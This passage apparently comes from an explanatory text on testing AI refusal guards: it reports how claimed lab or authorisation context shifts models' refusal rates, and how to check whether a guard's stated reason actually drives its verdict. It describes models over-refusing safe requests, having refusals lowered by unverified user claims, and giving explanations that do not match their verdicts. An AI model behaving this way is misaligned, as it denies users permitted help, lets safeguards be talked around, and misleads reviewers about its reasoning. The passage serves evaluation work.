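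Claims about the user can shift verdicts in either direction. When a prompt said the work was for a lab assignment, GPT-5.6 Terra's correct refusals in the *CyberDualEval* tests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. The same claim left Opus 5.5's refusals of risky requests unchanged but cut its help with safe ones from 53.4% to 37.0%. Campbell and colleagues found that deleting statements of authorisation from the students' requests lowered refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some changes of wording should change the verdict, such as adding that the user wants the harmful form. To test the other changes, the developer should ask each question in several ways and count any change of verdict as an error, even if the average stays the same.

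A mismatch between the reason and the verdict is the hardest failure to see. In the study of unjust rules by Pattison and colleagues, models engaged with the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5% of cases but generally declined to help. A right verdict can also come with a wrong reason. If the guard blocks the ordering question "because ostrin is a hazardous wax", it will sooner or later block the definition too. One part of *BioSecBench-Refusal* therefore counts a refusal as correct only if the agent also names a risk that a human reviewer had identified. This is a good check, but the agent can list several risks and only one has to match.

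A stricter test changes the details that the guard's explanation cites. Suppose the guard blocks the ordering question, and its explanation is that the user named the harmful product and asked about gaps. The tester removes both details, leaving only a question about the order of steps for polish, and runs it again. If the guard still blocks the question, the cited details did not produce the verdict.
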